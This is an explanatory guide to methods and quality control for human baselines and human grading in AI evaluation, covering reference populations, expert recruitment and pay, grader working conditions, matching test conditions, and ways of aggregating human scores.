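# Human Answers and Human Grading in AI Evaluation: Methods and Quality Control

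## What human answers and human grades are used for

AI evaluation means testing AI systems on set questions and tasks to find out what they can do and how well. Evaluators have some people answer the same questions as the model, to give its score a point of comparison, and have others judge the model's output.

In a small example, an evaluator writes ten short chemistry questions, called items, and stores the correct answers in an answer key. Five adults, the participants, take the test and get 9, 8, 7, 7 and 4 items right, a mean of 7. That mean, or any other summary of how people performed on the items, is a human baseline. A model then takes the same test and gets 8 right, which is above the participants' mean but below the best participant's score.

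The evaluator also asks the model to explain to a twelve-year-old why ice floats. No stored answer will match the explanation word for word, so three people score it using a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached. The explanation can earn one point each for stating that ice is less dense than water, explaining that water expands as it freezes, containing nothing false, and using words a twelve-year-old knows. The three graders (papers also call them annotators, raters or judges) give it 3, 3 and 2 points out of 4. The evaluator then gives the same explanation and rubric to a second language model, used as an automated grader, which awards 4 points.

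Evaluators use human answers and grades for five purposes: to give a model's score a reference point, to express task difficulty in human working time, to check that items are answerable and the answer key is right, to grade outputs that no program can score, and to check automated graders. Data that is good enough for one purpose can be useless for another.

### What people's answers are for

A score of 8 out of 10 tells a reader little without some idea of who else could get 8. In *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) write that machine-learning researchers conventionally consider a problem solved when the best system, working alone, surpasses a human baseline. Kulveit and colleagues would prefer that researchers test people and AI systems working together, but the convention stands for now.

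To support a claim of "human level" performance, a baseline must specify which people it represents and test them under the same conditions as the system. "Human level" on the chemistry test is different for the general public than for chemistry teachers. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Participants would get the same instructions, response format and tools as the system, and the evaluator would report the percentage of them that the system outperforms. In the example, the model outscored three of five participants, or 60%, but with only five people, each one accounts for 20 percentage points.

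Many benchmarks, the published sets of items on which developers compare models, fall well short of this. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 reports on benchmarks for models that interpret images. Of these, 52 gave no human baseline, and only one of the other 49 stated a time limit. The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) covers the details a reader needs to judge a comparison between humans and a model: the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, how much time they had, and any differences between their test and the model's.

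Human working time, by contrast, measures how big a task is. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, uses it as a scale of difficulty. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the 50% time horizon is the task length, in the time a human expert needs, at which an AI agent is expected to succeed half the time. The chemistry test scores can't be used for this because nobody timed the people who took it. The evaluator needs times from people with the right skills who worked steadily, along with a record of those who gave up. Collecting these times is expensive, since having two people do each of fifty 32-hour tasks takes 3,200 hours of skilled work.

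Even if human completion times are measured perfectly, tasks that take people longer may not be harder for models. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined this using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the systems than tasks that take 2 minutes, but outside that range difficulty rose steadily with human completion time. Moving from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for a model than moving from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

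People's answers can also reveal faults in the test. Suppose all five participants and the model gave the same answer to item 6 of the chemistry test, but it doesn't match the key. The most likely explanation is a mistake in the key. Correcting it would raise the participants' mean from 7 to 8 and the model's score from 8 to 9. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes wrong keys from two other faults: ambiguous questions, where the key accepts only one of several valid readings, and grading faults, where the scoring program rejects a correct answer because of its format.

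Such faults can be common. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used benchmark of very hard academic questions. They confirmed 668 as released, corrected 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Eight models scored on average 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the revised version. Bad items also become more common when a benchmark builder selects for difficulty, because a wrong answer key makes every correct answer look like a failure. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports an image recognition study of images selected because models had failed on them, in which 48% of the errors made by 36 other models were on images with wrong labels.

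A handful of people can be enough to check test items, if they can do the task. A representative sample of adults would be of little use in checking Humanity's Last Exam, and Zhai and colleagues relied on subject experts. For an easier item, two independent correct solutions are good evidence that it is answerable but poor evidence of how well people do on it.

The ARC-AGI benchmarks, sets of abstract puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for AI, show the difference. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) kept a task in its evaluation sets only if at least two people had solved it. The success rate of human attempts was 75% averaged by task, and 66% across all attempts at the individual test grids that make up the tasks. The selection rule raises such figures, because a task that only two people tried could stay in only if both solved it. For *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC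 Prize Foundation had ten people try each game-like environment and considered only those that at least two of them solved completely. The headline finding that humans can solve 100% of the environments would hold even if eight of the ten people who tried each environment failed it. The foundation takes its human baseline from a separate measurement, the median number of actions among the participants who finished each level (the higher of the two middle values when their number is even).

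### What people's grades are for

A program can compare a number with a key or run code against tests, but it cannot easily tell whether a summary has left out the most important fact. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, a review of computational linguistics papers, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) note that automated metrics work poorly on long texts, and researchers in the field still regard human evaluation as the gold standard. The most common arrangement in the reviewed papers is three graders.

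The choice of graders depends on the criterion. To find out whether readers find an explanation clear, the evaluator is measuring the graders' opinions and needs a sample of the intended readers. If the criterion is whether the explanation is true, the graders' opinions matter only as evidence of its accuracy, and one competent chemist is more useful than fifty passers-by. The rubric for the ice answer includes both kinds of criteria. In both cases the evaluator wants more than one grade per output, at least for a sample of outputs, to see how much the grades depend on who gave them.

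Human grading is slow, and evaluators increasingly use language models instead. Half of the papers that Mei and colleagues reviewed manually used automated graders, while the share of papers on long-form generation that use human evaluation has declined. Researchers also use human grades as the standard for testing these automated graders.

To check an automated grader, an evaluator needs human grades for each output, which a study comparing two models could do without. Suppose the human graders give two outputs 4 and 2 points, and the automated grader gives them 2 and 4. Both averages are 3, so an evaluator who kept only the averages would find perfect agreement, even though the automated grader ranked the two outputs in the wrong order. The human grades need to come from people who have not seen the automated ones, and the sample needs to include poor and borderline work. The human grades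 also have to be right, because otherwise an automated grader that catches an error three people missed will be recorded as mistaken.

### Reliability, validity and two kinds of error

Grades can be reliable without being valid. Reliability is how consistently a measurement gives the same result when it is repeated, with the same people or others. Validity is how well it measures what its makers say it measures.

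A second model might answer the question about ice by saying that it floats because air gets trapped inside it as it freezes. The answer is simple and sounds right, and most people have seen cloudy ice cubes, so three graders with no chemistry beyond school might each give it 4 points out of 4, and do so again a month later. Agreement statistics, which summarise how closely graders match, would show perfect reliability. But clear ice without bubbles floats too, because water molecules take up more room in the crystal than in the liquid, and a chemist would give the answer only one point, for its plain wording. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), a study of how people assess the output of language models, similarly attributes unnoticed errors to plausible wording, mental shortcuts and the effort of checking.

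Measurement theory, as described in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), links random error to reliability and systematic error to validity. Random error moves grades in no consistent direction, for example when a grader is tired, misreads a line, or wavers between 2 and 3. Systematic error shifts grades in the same direction each time.

Adding graders helps with only one of them. Let each grade be the true value plus a shared error $b$ plus an independent random error with standard deviation $\sigma$. The expected squared error of the average of $n$ grades is then

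$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

The second term shrinks as $n$ grows, but the first stays the same. If an output deserves 6 on a ten-point scale, all graders are 1 point too generous, and the random error is 2 points, the typical error (the square root of the expression) is 2.2 points with one grader, 1.4 with four and 1.02 with a hundred. The hundred graders would give an average near 7, with a narrow 95% confidence interval of roughly 6.6 to 7.4 that excludes the true value. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) also warns that systematic error can produce misleading conclusions even in large samples.

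If one grader is harsh and another lenient, each makes a systematic error, but averaging grades across a large and varied pool partly cancels these individual errors. Averaging does not remove errors the graders share, such as those caused by a common gap in their knowledge or a badly worded criterion in the rubric.

The harm from a systematic error depends on how the human data are used. If graders give every output 1 point too many, the absolute scores are wrong but the ranking of two models is unaffected. If they are generous only to confident prose, the model that writes more confidently gets an unfair advantage. The same applies to human working times. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's estimates to allow for error in the human times. Including the uncertainty in those times widened the confidence intervals of the models' time horizons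 by 14%. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, as expected if the error multiplies all the times by the same factor. An error that grows with task length would not cancel out in this way. Such an error could arise if stronger participants took on the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test this.

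### Why evaluators still use people in 2026

Models now match or beat specialists on many tasks with checkable answers. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities that matter for AI research and development are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Models seem to do less well on tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found no use for any of the evaluations that models had designed, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

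This unevenness may arise because some answers are easier to verify than others. The research group Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI progress is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check answers and developers can therefore train models on the results. It cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to verify. The clearest evidence that models outperform people therefore comes from the areas where evaluators need human graders least.

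People remain hard to replace for other purposes. Measuring how long a specialist takes on a task, or whether a reader can follow an explanation, requires human participants, however capable models become. An automated grader may miss the same errors as the model it grades, so someone has to check its grades against an independent standard. When a strong model disagrees with an answer key, either could be wrong. Zhai and colleagues used repeated attempts by several models to flag suspect questions in Humanity's Last Exam, but left the final decisions to human experts.

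Grading decisions get harder as models improve. A grader who could not have solved a problem will struggle to tell a correct solution from a convincing wrong one, and few people are qualified to grade the hardest items.

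## Choosing, recruiting and paying the people

"Human level" depends on who took the test, so before recruiting anyone, the evaluator has to choose which group of people "human" stands for (the reference population).

### Deciding whom "human" stands for

Most evaluators choose from four groups, and each supports a different claim.

| Who takes the test | What the result can support | Where it falls short |
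|---|---|---|
| A representative sample of adults | The model outscores a stated share of adults in the country sampled | Most adults cannot attempt specialist items |
| Crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online | The model outscores people who take on such work | They may differ from other adults in age, schooling and practice with tests |
| Practising specialists | The model does a job's tasks as well as the people selected from that job | The result depends heavily on how the evaluator selected them |
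| The researchers or their students | Someone who knows the material can solve the items | They are few, highly educated and sometimes familiar with the test |

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* that human references in AI research tend to come from people who are easy to recruit, such as graduate students, collaborators and crowd workers.

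Burnell and colleagues propose sampling adults with at least upper secondary education. They want a broad sample because they are interested in the full range of human ability, but they set a minimum level of schooling because real-world tasks call for knowledge that people usually develop by adulthood and through formal education. The minimum raises the human baseline against which the model is compared. Suppose 60% of adults with that schooling can solve an item, 30% of those without it can, and three adults in ten lack it. The baseline is then 60% with the restriction and 51% without.

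Even a good sample reveals little about the most able people, since only about two in 200 adults are above the 99th percentile. Burnell and colleagues would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions from a system that reached that percentile on every ability they list.

People from the general population would mostly guess on specialist items, so the evaluator needs specialists. If there are too few to recruit, *STREAM (ChemBio)* allows a developer to omit the human baseline, provided it explains why and offers another reference point, such as earlier models' scores or expert judgement.

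### Rescaling results to the world population

Romero and colleagues propose a way around the shortage of representative samples. They start from test items with known human success rates, taken from sources such as the school assessments PISA and TIMSS and the reasoning test ICAR. For each item, they give a language model the success rate and a description of the people tested, and ask what share of the whole world population would succeed. They then convert that share, *p*, into a difficulty level:

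$$L = -\log_B(p)$$

With a base *B* of 10, an item that one person in ten can solve is at level 1, and an item that one in a hundred can solve is at level 2. A language model also rates how much each item draws on each of 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge. In principle, an evaluator could then place a new benchmark on the same scales without testing anyone.

The method assumes that a language model can correct for differences between populations. Romero and colleagues tested this by giving models the success rate of a subgroup, such as younger participants, and asking them to estimate the rate in the full sample. This helped on ICAR, where the average error was 3 to 4 percentage points, compared with 6.8 for using the subgroup's rate unadjusted. On TIMSS, where the subgroups were countries, it mostly made the estimates worse. The models' errors were 12 to 16 points, compared with 12.9 for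 using one country's rate unadjusted. The models' estimates also had a correlation of only 0.53 to 0.71 with the true rates, compared with 0.83 for the unadjusted rates.

The TIMSS results were worst for countries culturally distant from the English-speaking world. The correlation was about 0.59 in a group of mainly Western countries, including the United States and England, and about 0.02 in a group that included Singapore, Korea, Egypt and Indonesia. Romero and colleagues grouped the countries by how well the models had done, so some gap was inevitable, but which countries fell into the weaker group is a bad sign for a scale meant to represent the world. These tests also don't check the final step, from people who sat a test to everyone alive, because nobody has tested a sample of the whole world.

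A second assumption is that one level means the same thing on every scale, but the estimated bases ranged from about 1.3 for spatial reasoning to 32 for volume (which reflects how long a task takes). Going up five levels would cut the success rate by a factor of about three for spatial reasoning and more than 30 million for volume. For social cognition, tasks at higher levels came out easier, which Romero and colleagues attribute to a lack of examples.

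The choice of population is also debatable. The population includes babies and people with cognitive decline, and Romero and colleagues acknowledge that this may make "human level" easier to reach. If a quarter of the population is too young to try an item and 60% of the rest can solve it, the success rate for the whole population is 45%. For now, the scales are better suited to rough comparisons between benchmarks than to comparing models with people.

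### Recruiting specialists

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, which tests models on work tasks from 44 occupations, is a well-documented example of selective recruitment. As Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, describe it, the process had these steps:

1. Applicants needed at least four years' experience in the occupation. Those selected had an average of 14.
2. Their résumés had to show professional recognition, promotion and management responsibility.
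3. They had to pass a video interview and a background check.
4. They completed training and passed a quiz.
5. The researchers read all the early tasks and promoted people who consistently wrote good ones to reviewer. The best reviewers became lead reviewers, who found and trained others.

Fewer than 10% of applicants were selected to contribute tasks to the full set, and each occupation had at least five qualified professionals. Their former employers include Goldman Sachs, Apple and the US Department of Defense.

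This procedure makes it likely that the tasks are realistic and the experts' work is good. It also means that a model that matches these people has matched experienced professionals with a record of promotion, and may well be ahead of the typical member of the occupation. The experts who set the tasks also supplied the human work that graders compared with the models' output, so the baseline does not show how a colleague new to the task would have done. A drawback of promoting reviewers from within is that people who already share the researchers' idea of good work choose the next reviewers. With as few as five people in an occupation, the habits of one firm or speciality can have a large influence.

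Recruiting by application also favours people who want extra work, so the busiest specialists are probably under-represented. According to bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026), the professionals who train and evaluate AI models through online platforms include people facing layoffs, underemployed writers, full-time workers with side jobs and recent graduates with advanced degrees.

Many evaluators instead recruit colleagues and former colleagues. They can be more confident that these people have the skills and will make an effort, and they can skip most of the vetting. But the participants are likely to have similar training to the evaluators, and some will know what result the evaluators hope for.

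In snowball recruitment, participants recruit further participants. Kim, Im and colleagues (2026) used it in *PICON* to find 63 people in several countries, and compared these people's consistency under questioning with that of language models playing a person. They avoided crowdsourcing platforms because they feared AI-generated or careless answers. They recruited for about five rounds, until the scores stabilised. Stable scores show that adding more people from the same networks would not change the average much, but people outside those networks might still score differently.

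Snowball samples also contain less information than their size suggests, because friends resemble each other. If each chain of acquaintances has *m* people, and the scores of people in the same chain have correlation *r*, then *n* participants are worth roughly

$$\frac{n}{1 + (m-1)r}$$

independent ones. With seven chains of nine people and a correlation of 0.2, for instance, 63 participants would be worth about 24. An evaluator who records who recruited whom can estimate the correlation and widen the confidence interval accordingly.

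### Screening without distorting the baseline

A screening test can check that people read the language well, have suitable equipment and understand the instructions. If the claim is about pharmacists, it can also check that they have a pharmacist's licence. Screening people on the skill that the evaluation measures is a mistake.

Suppose half of the adults in the reference population get 90% of a benchmark's items right and the other half get 50%, so the population average is 70%. To get "serious" participants, the evaluator admits only people who get at least four of five sample items right. About 92% of the stronger group pass, but only 19% of the weaker group do. Of every 100 people screened, about 46 from the stronger group and 9 from the weaker group remain, and their average on new items is 83%. A model that scores 78% would be above the population average but below the published human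 baseline.

Counting the five screening items in the results makes the problem worse. Participants who passed averaged 91% on those items, partly because weaker participants passed only if they were lucky. The same people would average 83% on new items.

The evaluator can avoid this problem by screening on something other than the measured skill, or by narrowing the claim to "adults who passed this test". Publishing how many people were screened, how many passed and the pass mark lets readers judge the effect of the screening.

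Graders who judge whether answers are true should be screened for that skill. But when the evaluator wants readers' opinions, screening graders by how closely their ratings match the researchers' will select people who share the researchers' taste.

### How pay changes the work

A grader who earns $2 per answer makes $24 an hour by spending five minutes on each and $12 an hour by spending ten. Paying per answer is easy to budget for, but it penalises careful work, especially on hard items. Hourly pay removes the reward for rushing but gives people a reason to work slowly, which matters a lot if the evaluator is also measuring working time.

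A flat fee for a whole session is a form of piece pay, so slower participants earn less per hour. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026) reports two randomised trials on writing with AI. One paid $5 for a session that took 25 minutes on average, and the other paid $4 for a session that took 12, or about $12 and $20 an hour before bonuses. Someone who needed 20 minutes for the second session would earn only $12 an hour. Evaluators should set the fee after a pilot, using the times of slower participants and including the time for instructions and screening.

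People direct their effort towards whatever earns a bonus. In two trials, Jo and Raghavan recruited 200 and 400 people through the online platform Prolific and promised half of them a bonus for originality and the other half a bonus for technical quality. Among participants who had an AI assistant, those offered the originality bonus kept using it but copied less of its text word for word. Their writing was also more varied, although this difference was statistically significant only in the larger trial. Its technical quality was somewhat lower. The originality bonus went only to the top entries, while anyone who met the standard could earn the quality bonus, so the trials show the effect of the whole payment scheme rather than the criterion alone.

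In a human baseline, a bonus for correct answers encourages participants to try hard, but also to look answers up. Bonuses for fast completion, which METR has used in its studies of working time, are better suited to measuring speed than accuracy. Paying graders for agreeing with each other is riskier, because a grader who notices an error that others are likely to miss earns more by not reporting it.

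Specialist pay can dominate the budget. Patwardhan and colleagues valued expert review at the median wage for each occupation, which came to $86 for an average of 109 minutes, or about $47 an hour. They note that this probably understates what such experienced people cost. Each model needed 1,980 gradings (nine on each of 220 tasks), which took more than an hour each on average. Even at one hour per grading, the bill per model would be about $93,000 at $47 an hour and $297,000 at $150, a rate that bianet reports for specialists on AI training platforms. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) gives $400 an hour as the advertised rate for civil rights attorneys.

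### Conditions in the grading industry

Advertised rates are a poor guide to what most workers earn. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor, a start-up that sells training data to AI companies, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, an average of about $133 each. In lower-paid parts of the market, 160 US data workers surveyed in 2025 for AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reported a median wage of $15 an hour and a median of 29 paid hours a week. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% of respondents were paid for that time. For someone paid $15 an hour for 29 hours, eight more unpaid hours would reduce the effective wage to less than $12.

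The survey probably overstates the problems somewhat, because a union and an advocacy group recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, where dissatisfied people may be more likely to answer. It also covers many kinds of data work besides expert grading. But some of its findings bear directly on data quality. Most respondents (87%) said they regularly received tasks they had not been adequately trained for. More than half of those given estimated completion times felt the estimates were often too short for accurate work.

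Time limits can also turn an hourly wage into pay per task. In a lawsuit, a former worker for the data company Scale AI alleged that the company promised $25 to $40 an hour, then reduced or refused payment when projects ran over the limit (Virginia Lawyers Weekly, *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification*, 2025). Scale AI later agreed to pay $12.5 million over claims that it had wrongly treated employees as contractors, while denying liability, according to a law firm's blog post (King & Siegel, *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*). Mercor faces a similar suit, filed in May 2026, and has asked the judge to send it to arbitration (Morse, *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit*, 2026).

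Well-paid work can be insecure too. A writer using the name Katya described her experience in a Chinese-language feature, 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). Mercor hired her to write model answers and grading criteria, but the project stopped two days after she started. The company then offered her a job assessing chatbot conversations, with an induction 45 minutes later on a Sunday evening. She accepted and worked until she had to sleep. One account cannot establish how common this is, but it shows how insecure work can produce tired graders. Evaluators who buy grades through a supplier should ask what the graders earn, how long their shifts are and whether they are paid for training.

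### Ethics review, consent and welfare

Before a study begins, an ethics committee independent of the researchers, called an institutional review board in the United States, examines its risks, payments and consent procedure. Kim and colleagues obtained approval from such a committee and informed consent from all participants. They needed the review because they questioned participants at length about their lives and checked the participants' claims online.

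Company evaluations often fall outside the legal requirements, which in the United States apply mainly to federally funded research. A board may also decide that graders are not research subjects if the study examines only the model's output. That reasoning is weaker when the evaluator records graders' working times, compares individuals or shows them disturbing material.

For consent to be informed, people need to know what they will do, how long it will take, what they will earn, what the evaluator will record and who will receive the data. They should be able to stop without losing the pay they have earned. Katya's case falls short of this standard. Mercor required monitoring software on her computer, and nobody told her whose model she was training or why. After a data breach, at least seven proposed class actions accused Mercor of exposing contractors' recorded job interviews, facial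 biometric data and screenshots, according to the commentary site Law in Action. The plaintiffs also allege that the company shared monitoring data with clients. The simplest way to reduce these risks is to collect less, for example by logging when a grader opens and submits an item instead of recording the whole screen.

Safety evaluations may require people to read threats, sexual abuse or instructions for violence, and these people often get little support. Only 23% of the workers surveyed by AWU-CWA and TechEquity had health insurance from their employer. Evaluators can warn graders about the content before they accept the job, limit the time they spend on it each day, hide images until the grader chooses to view them, and pay for breaks and counselling. Graders also need to be able to skip an item without losing pay.

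Skipping affects the results, because the graders who don't skip may be less sensitive. Suppose 40% of graders skip the most violent outputs, which they would have rated 4 out of 5 for severity, and the rest rate them 2. The recorded average is 2, but it would have been 2.8 if everyone had rated them. The evaluator should record every skipped item and report the share skipped, and should never press people to continue.

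## Collecting human answers that can be compared with a model's

Suppose the five adults who took the ten-question chemistry test worked from memory, while the model could search the web and had three tries at each question. We would then learn little about who knows more chemistry by comparing the model's 8 correct answers with the adults' mean of 7. A fair comparison needs the same items, instructions, examples, answer format, tools, time, number of attempts and scoring on both sides. Some of these conditions are easy to match, but making others identical is impossible or puts one side at a disadvantage.

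### Performance and competence

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, what someone is capable of, from performance, what they do on a given occasion. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) gives the example of one student who does well by cheating and another who knows the material but fails out of anxiety. Psychologists consider both possibilities in people, but the paper argues that researchers studying language models almost always consider only the first, that a model succeeded without being competent.

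A model can also fail a test despite having the ability being tested. A base model, which has learned only to continue text, may be unable to answer a psychological test in the required format. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the probabilities it assigns to different continuations may still show the relevant ability. For such reasons, Firestone argued in 2020 for "species-fair" comparisons, which *Just aware enough* (2026) describes as taking machines' particular constraints into account.

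*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses "anthropofabulation", the bias of judging models against an inflated idea of human ability. A researcher might expect near-perfect grammar judgements from a model while dismissing people's mistakes as lapses of attention. Testing people on the same items as the model records their mistakes too.

A human baseline measures people's performance under specific conditions. *H-ARC* (2024), a study of how people do on the original ARC puzzles, warns that its average scores describe a typical Amazon Mechanical Turk worker at a particular rate of pay. Bonuses for correct answers, more time pressure or a broader sample might have changed those scores. Whether anyone can solve a puzzle at all is closer to a measure of competence and should depend less on such conditions.

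### What has to match

People can rarely complete a whole benchmark, so evaluators often give them a random sample of the items. The model's score then has to come from the same sample. If a model gets 80% of 1,000 items right but only 72% of the 100 that people answered, evaluators should compare the human score with 72%. The model may also have been trained on the items and answers, an advantage that participants seldom have. Burnell and colleagues recommend private test items for this reason.

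Human participants can have an advantage even when they and the model get identical instructions. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that participants often get practice questions that models do not. Even without practice, someone who has answered fifty items knows what the evaluator wants, while the model usually gets each item without seeing the earlier ones. Including a few worked examples in the model's prompt can offset some of this advantage.

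Models sometimes do badly because they fail to follow the answer format, not because they can't answer the question. *HumanVQA* tested InstructBLIP on two-option questions about images, and it scored 52%, barely better than guessing, whichever prompt was used. The paper excluded the model because it was unclear whether it was bad at the questions or at following instructions.

Which tools to allow depends on the claim being tested. Burnell and colleagues would test a system with everything built into it, though they acknowledge that this is a little like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. To test whether a model could do an accountant's job, an evaluator should let the accountant use a spreadsheet. To compare mental arithmetic, the evaluator would have to take the calculator away from both the accountant and the model, which may be impossible if the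 calculator is part of the system.

Time is the hardest condition to match, because a minute of a model's time has no clear human equivalent. The closest measure to human working time is the amount of text the model generates while reasoning. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI (2026), in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, report that accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam rose with output length up to about 16,000 tokens (word fragments) and then fell. Models may write more on harder questions, so the fall does not prove that extra reasoning lowered accuracy. Evaluators can at least state both limits, in minutes for people and in tokens for the model.

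A time limit can also act as a hidden screening test. *HumanVQA* rejected online sessions that took longer than 140 minutes, which removed 33 of the 153 people who began its main online study. If slow participants are more careful or less able than others, excluding them shifts the human baseline.

Extra attempts raise scores quickly. Someone who solves 70% of puzzles on the first try would solve 91% with two independent tries and 97% with three. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) counted a single attempt for both people and models, whereas other evaluations on ARC puzzles have allowed two or three. Giving people and models the same number of attempts still doesn't treat them quite equally, because people remember their first try and a model can start afresh. Zhai and colleagues ran each model five times per question and averaged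 the results, which gives a steadier estimate of its single-attempt score without giving it extra chances.

Scoring rules for people and models can differ unintentionally. *HumanVQA* dropped online trials in which a participant pressed neither answer key, but counted models' unusable answers as wrong. Both made up less than 0.2% of responses, so the difference hardly matters there. But if a model gave unusable answers to 10% of questions and got 80% of the rest right, it would score 80% under the rule for people and 72% under the rule for models.

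Canaan and Togelius (2019), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, concluded that there is no completely fair way to compare people and AI on a game. The same is probably true of most other tests. An evaluator can still match the conditions that matter most for the claim and describe the others in enough detail for readers to see whether each one favours people or the model.

### How viewing conditions change a human score

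*HumanVQA* directly tests how much the conditions matter. The researchers took 96 questions about images from each of ten benchmarks, 960 in all, and kept only the right answer and one wrong answer for each. Participants saw the image either for 80 milliseconds, generally too short to move the eyes, or for as long as they liked. They read the question either before the image or only afterwards. A hundred people took part online and 20 in person, and another 33 answered some of the questions with their original options. The 153 participants completed 35,136 trials in total.

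The researchers also tested 20 models on the same questions. The table compares them with the 100 online participants.

| What participants saw | Human accuracy | 95% interval | Models scoring higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image for 80 ms, then question | 66.9% | 65.3–68.7% | 13 of 20 |
| Question, then image for 80 ms | 68.7% | 66.9–70.5% | 13 of 20 |
| Image without time limit, then question | 75.8% | 73.9–77.5% | 7 of 20 |
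| Question, then image without time limit | 81.0% | 79.4–82.5% | 6 of 20 |

Seven models are therefore above or below "human level" depending only on how people saw the pictures. On the RealWorldQA benchmark, the gap between the hardest and easiest conditions was 24 points. Knowing the question in advance added 5.2 points when people had unlimited viewing time, but only 1.8 when they had a brief glimpse.

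No single condition matches all 20 models. The last condition fits the 14 that process the image and question together. The other six process the image without the question, which is more like a person seeing the picture first.

The number of answer options had an even larger effect. On 192 questions, restoring the original two to five options cut human accuracy by 16 to 21 points, depending on the viewing condition. Most of this comes from guessing. With two options a guess is right half the time, and with the original options about a quarter of the time. If $a$ is accuracy and $c$ is the accuracy of pure guessing, the share of the possible improvement over guessing that people achieved is

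$$\frac{a-c}{1-c}$$

In the easiest viewing condition, people's accuracy fell from 73.6% with two options to 57.8% with the original options, but their score corrected for guessing fell only from 0.47 to 0.44. In the hardest condition, accuracy fell from 59.2% to 41.1%, while the corrected score rose slightly, from 0.18 to 0.21. Raw percentages from different formats can't be compared. A model that scores 60% with the original options looks much worse than people who score 73.6% with two, but people score only 57.8% with the original options.

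Three of the benchmarks had each published a single human score. For Winoground, the published 89.5% is close to the 87.5% that participants reached in the easiest condition. But the researchers could not reproduce the published scores for MMVP (95.7%, against at most 82.5% in their study) or V\* (98.95%, against at most 60.6%). The comparison is rough because the published scores cover the full benchmarks in their original formats. However, the study's two-option format should have made the questions easier, so it can't explain why people did worse.

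The display probably lowered people's scores on V\*, which asks about small details in large images. Images were at most 6.7 inches wide and participants could not zoom in, so some details may have been too small to see. On one V\* question, 13 of the 14 models that read image and question together were right, while at most two of five people were right in any condition. The published human scores were meant only to show that the tasks were solvable, and a more favourable set-up is reasonable for that purpose.

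The study is limited by its fixed screen size and two-option format. It also covers only English-speaking adults and includes no open-ended questions. Each question had only four to nine online answers per condition, which is enough to average over 960 questions but too few to draw conclusions about any one of them.

For human baselines on image questions, the researchers recommend the following:

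- Show the question first and let people look at the image for as long as they like.
- Use the same items, options and scoring for people and models.
- Where small details matter, let people zoom in or view the image at full resolution, or label the score as limited by the display.
- Report the viewing time, question order, image size and resolution, viewing distance, answer format, number of participants per item and how far they agreed.

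They describe the result as a standard reference point, not the best people can do. Most of the advice also applies to text, where an evaluator should report whether participants saw the question before the passage and whether they could reread the passage while answering.

A model's predictions of what people would answer can't replace answers collected from people. The researchers told 12 models to predict what a person would answer in each viewing condition. The accuracy of the predicted answers varied by at most 3 points between conditions, compared with 14 points for people's own answers.

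### Average, majority and best individual

Even with perfectly matched conditions, the same answers can produce several different "human scores". Suppose five people answer 100 yes-or-no questions, and each of them independently has a 70% chance of getting any question right. Their average is about 70%. If the evaluator instead takes the majority answer to each question, it is right whenever at least three of the five are:

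$$10(0.7^3)(0.3^2) + 5(0.7^4)(0.3) + 0.7^5 \approx 0.84$$

A model that scores 78% is above one human score and below the other.

| Human score | Value | Model at 78% | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 70% | Above | A typical participant |
| Best individual | About 75% | Above | The top scorer on this occasion |
| Majority answer | 84% | Below | A panel that votes |
| At least one of five right | 99.8% | Below | Whether anyone in the group can solve the item |

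The top scorer in this example came first by luck, because all five people are equally able. The top score also rises with the number of participants. The best of fifty such people would score about 80%, enough to beat the model. Burnell and colleagues note that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. An evaluator who wants to know how good the top scorer is can test that person again on new items.

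The majority's advantage depends on people making different mistakes. Suppose each participant has a 90% chance of answering correctly on half of the questions and a 50% chance on the rest. The average is still 70%, but the majority of five is now right only 75% of the time, and the model at 78% beats it. If everyone gets the same half of the questions right and has a 40% chance on each of the others, the majority scores 66%, which is worse than the average. The evaluator therefore has to calculate the majority score from the actual answers.

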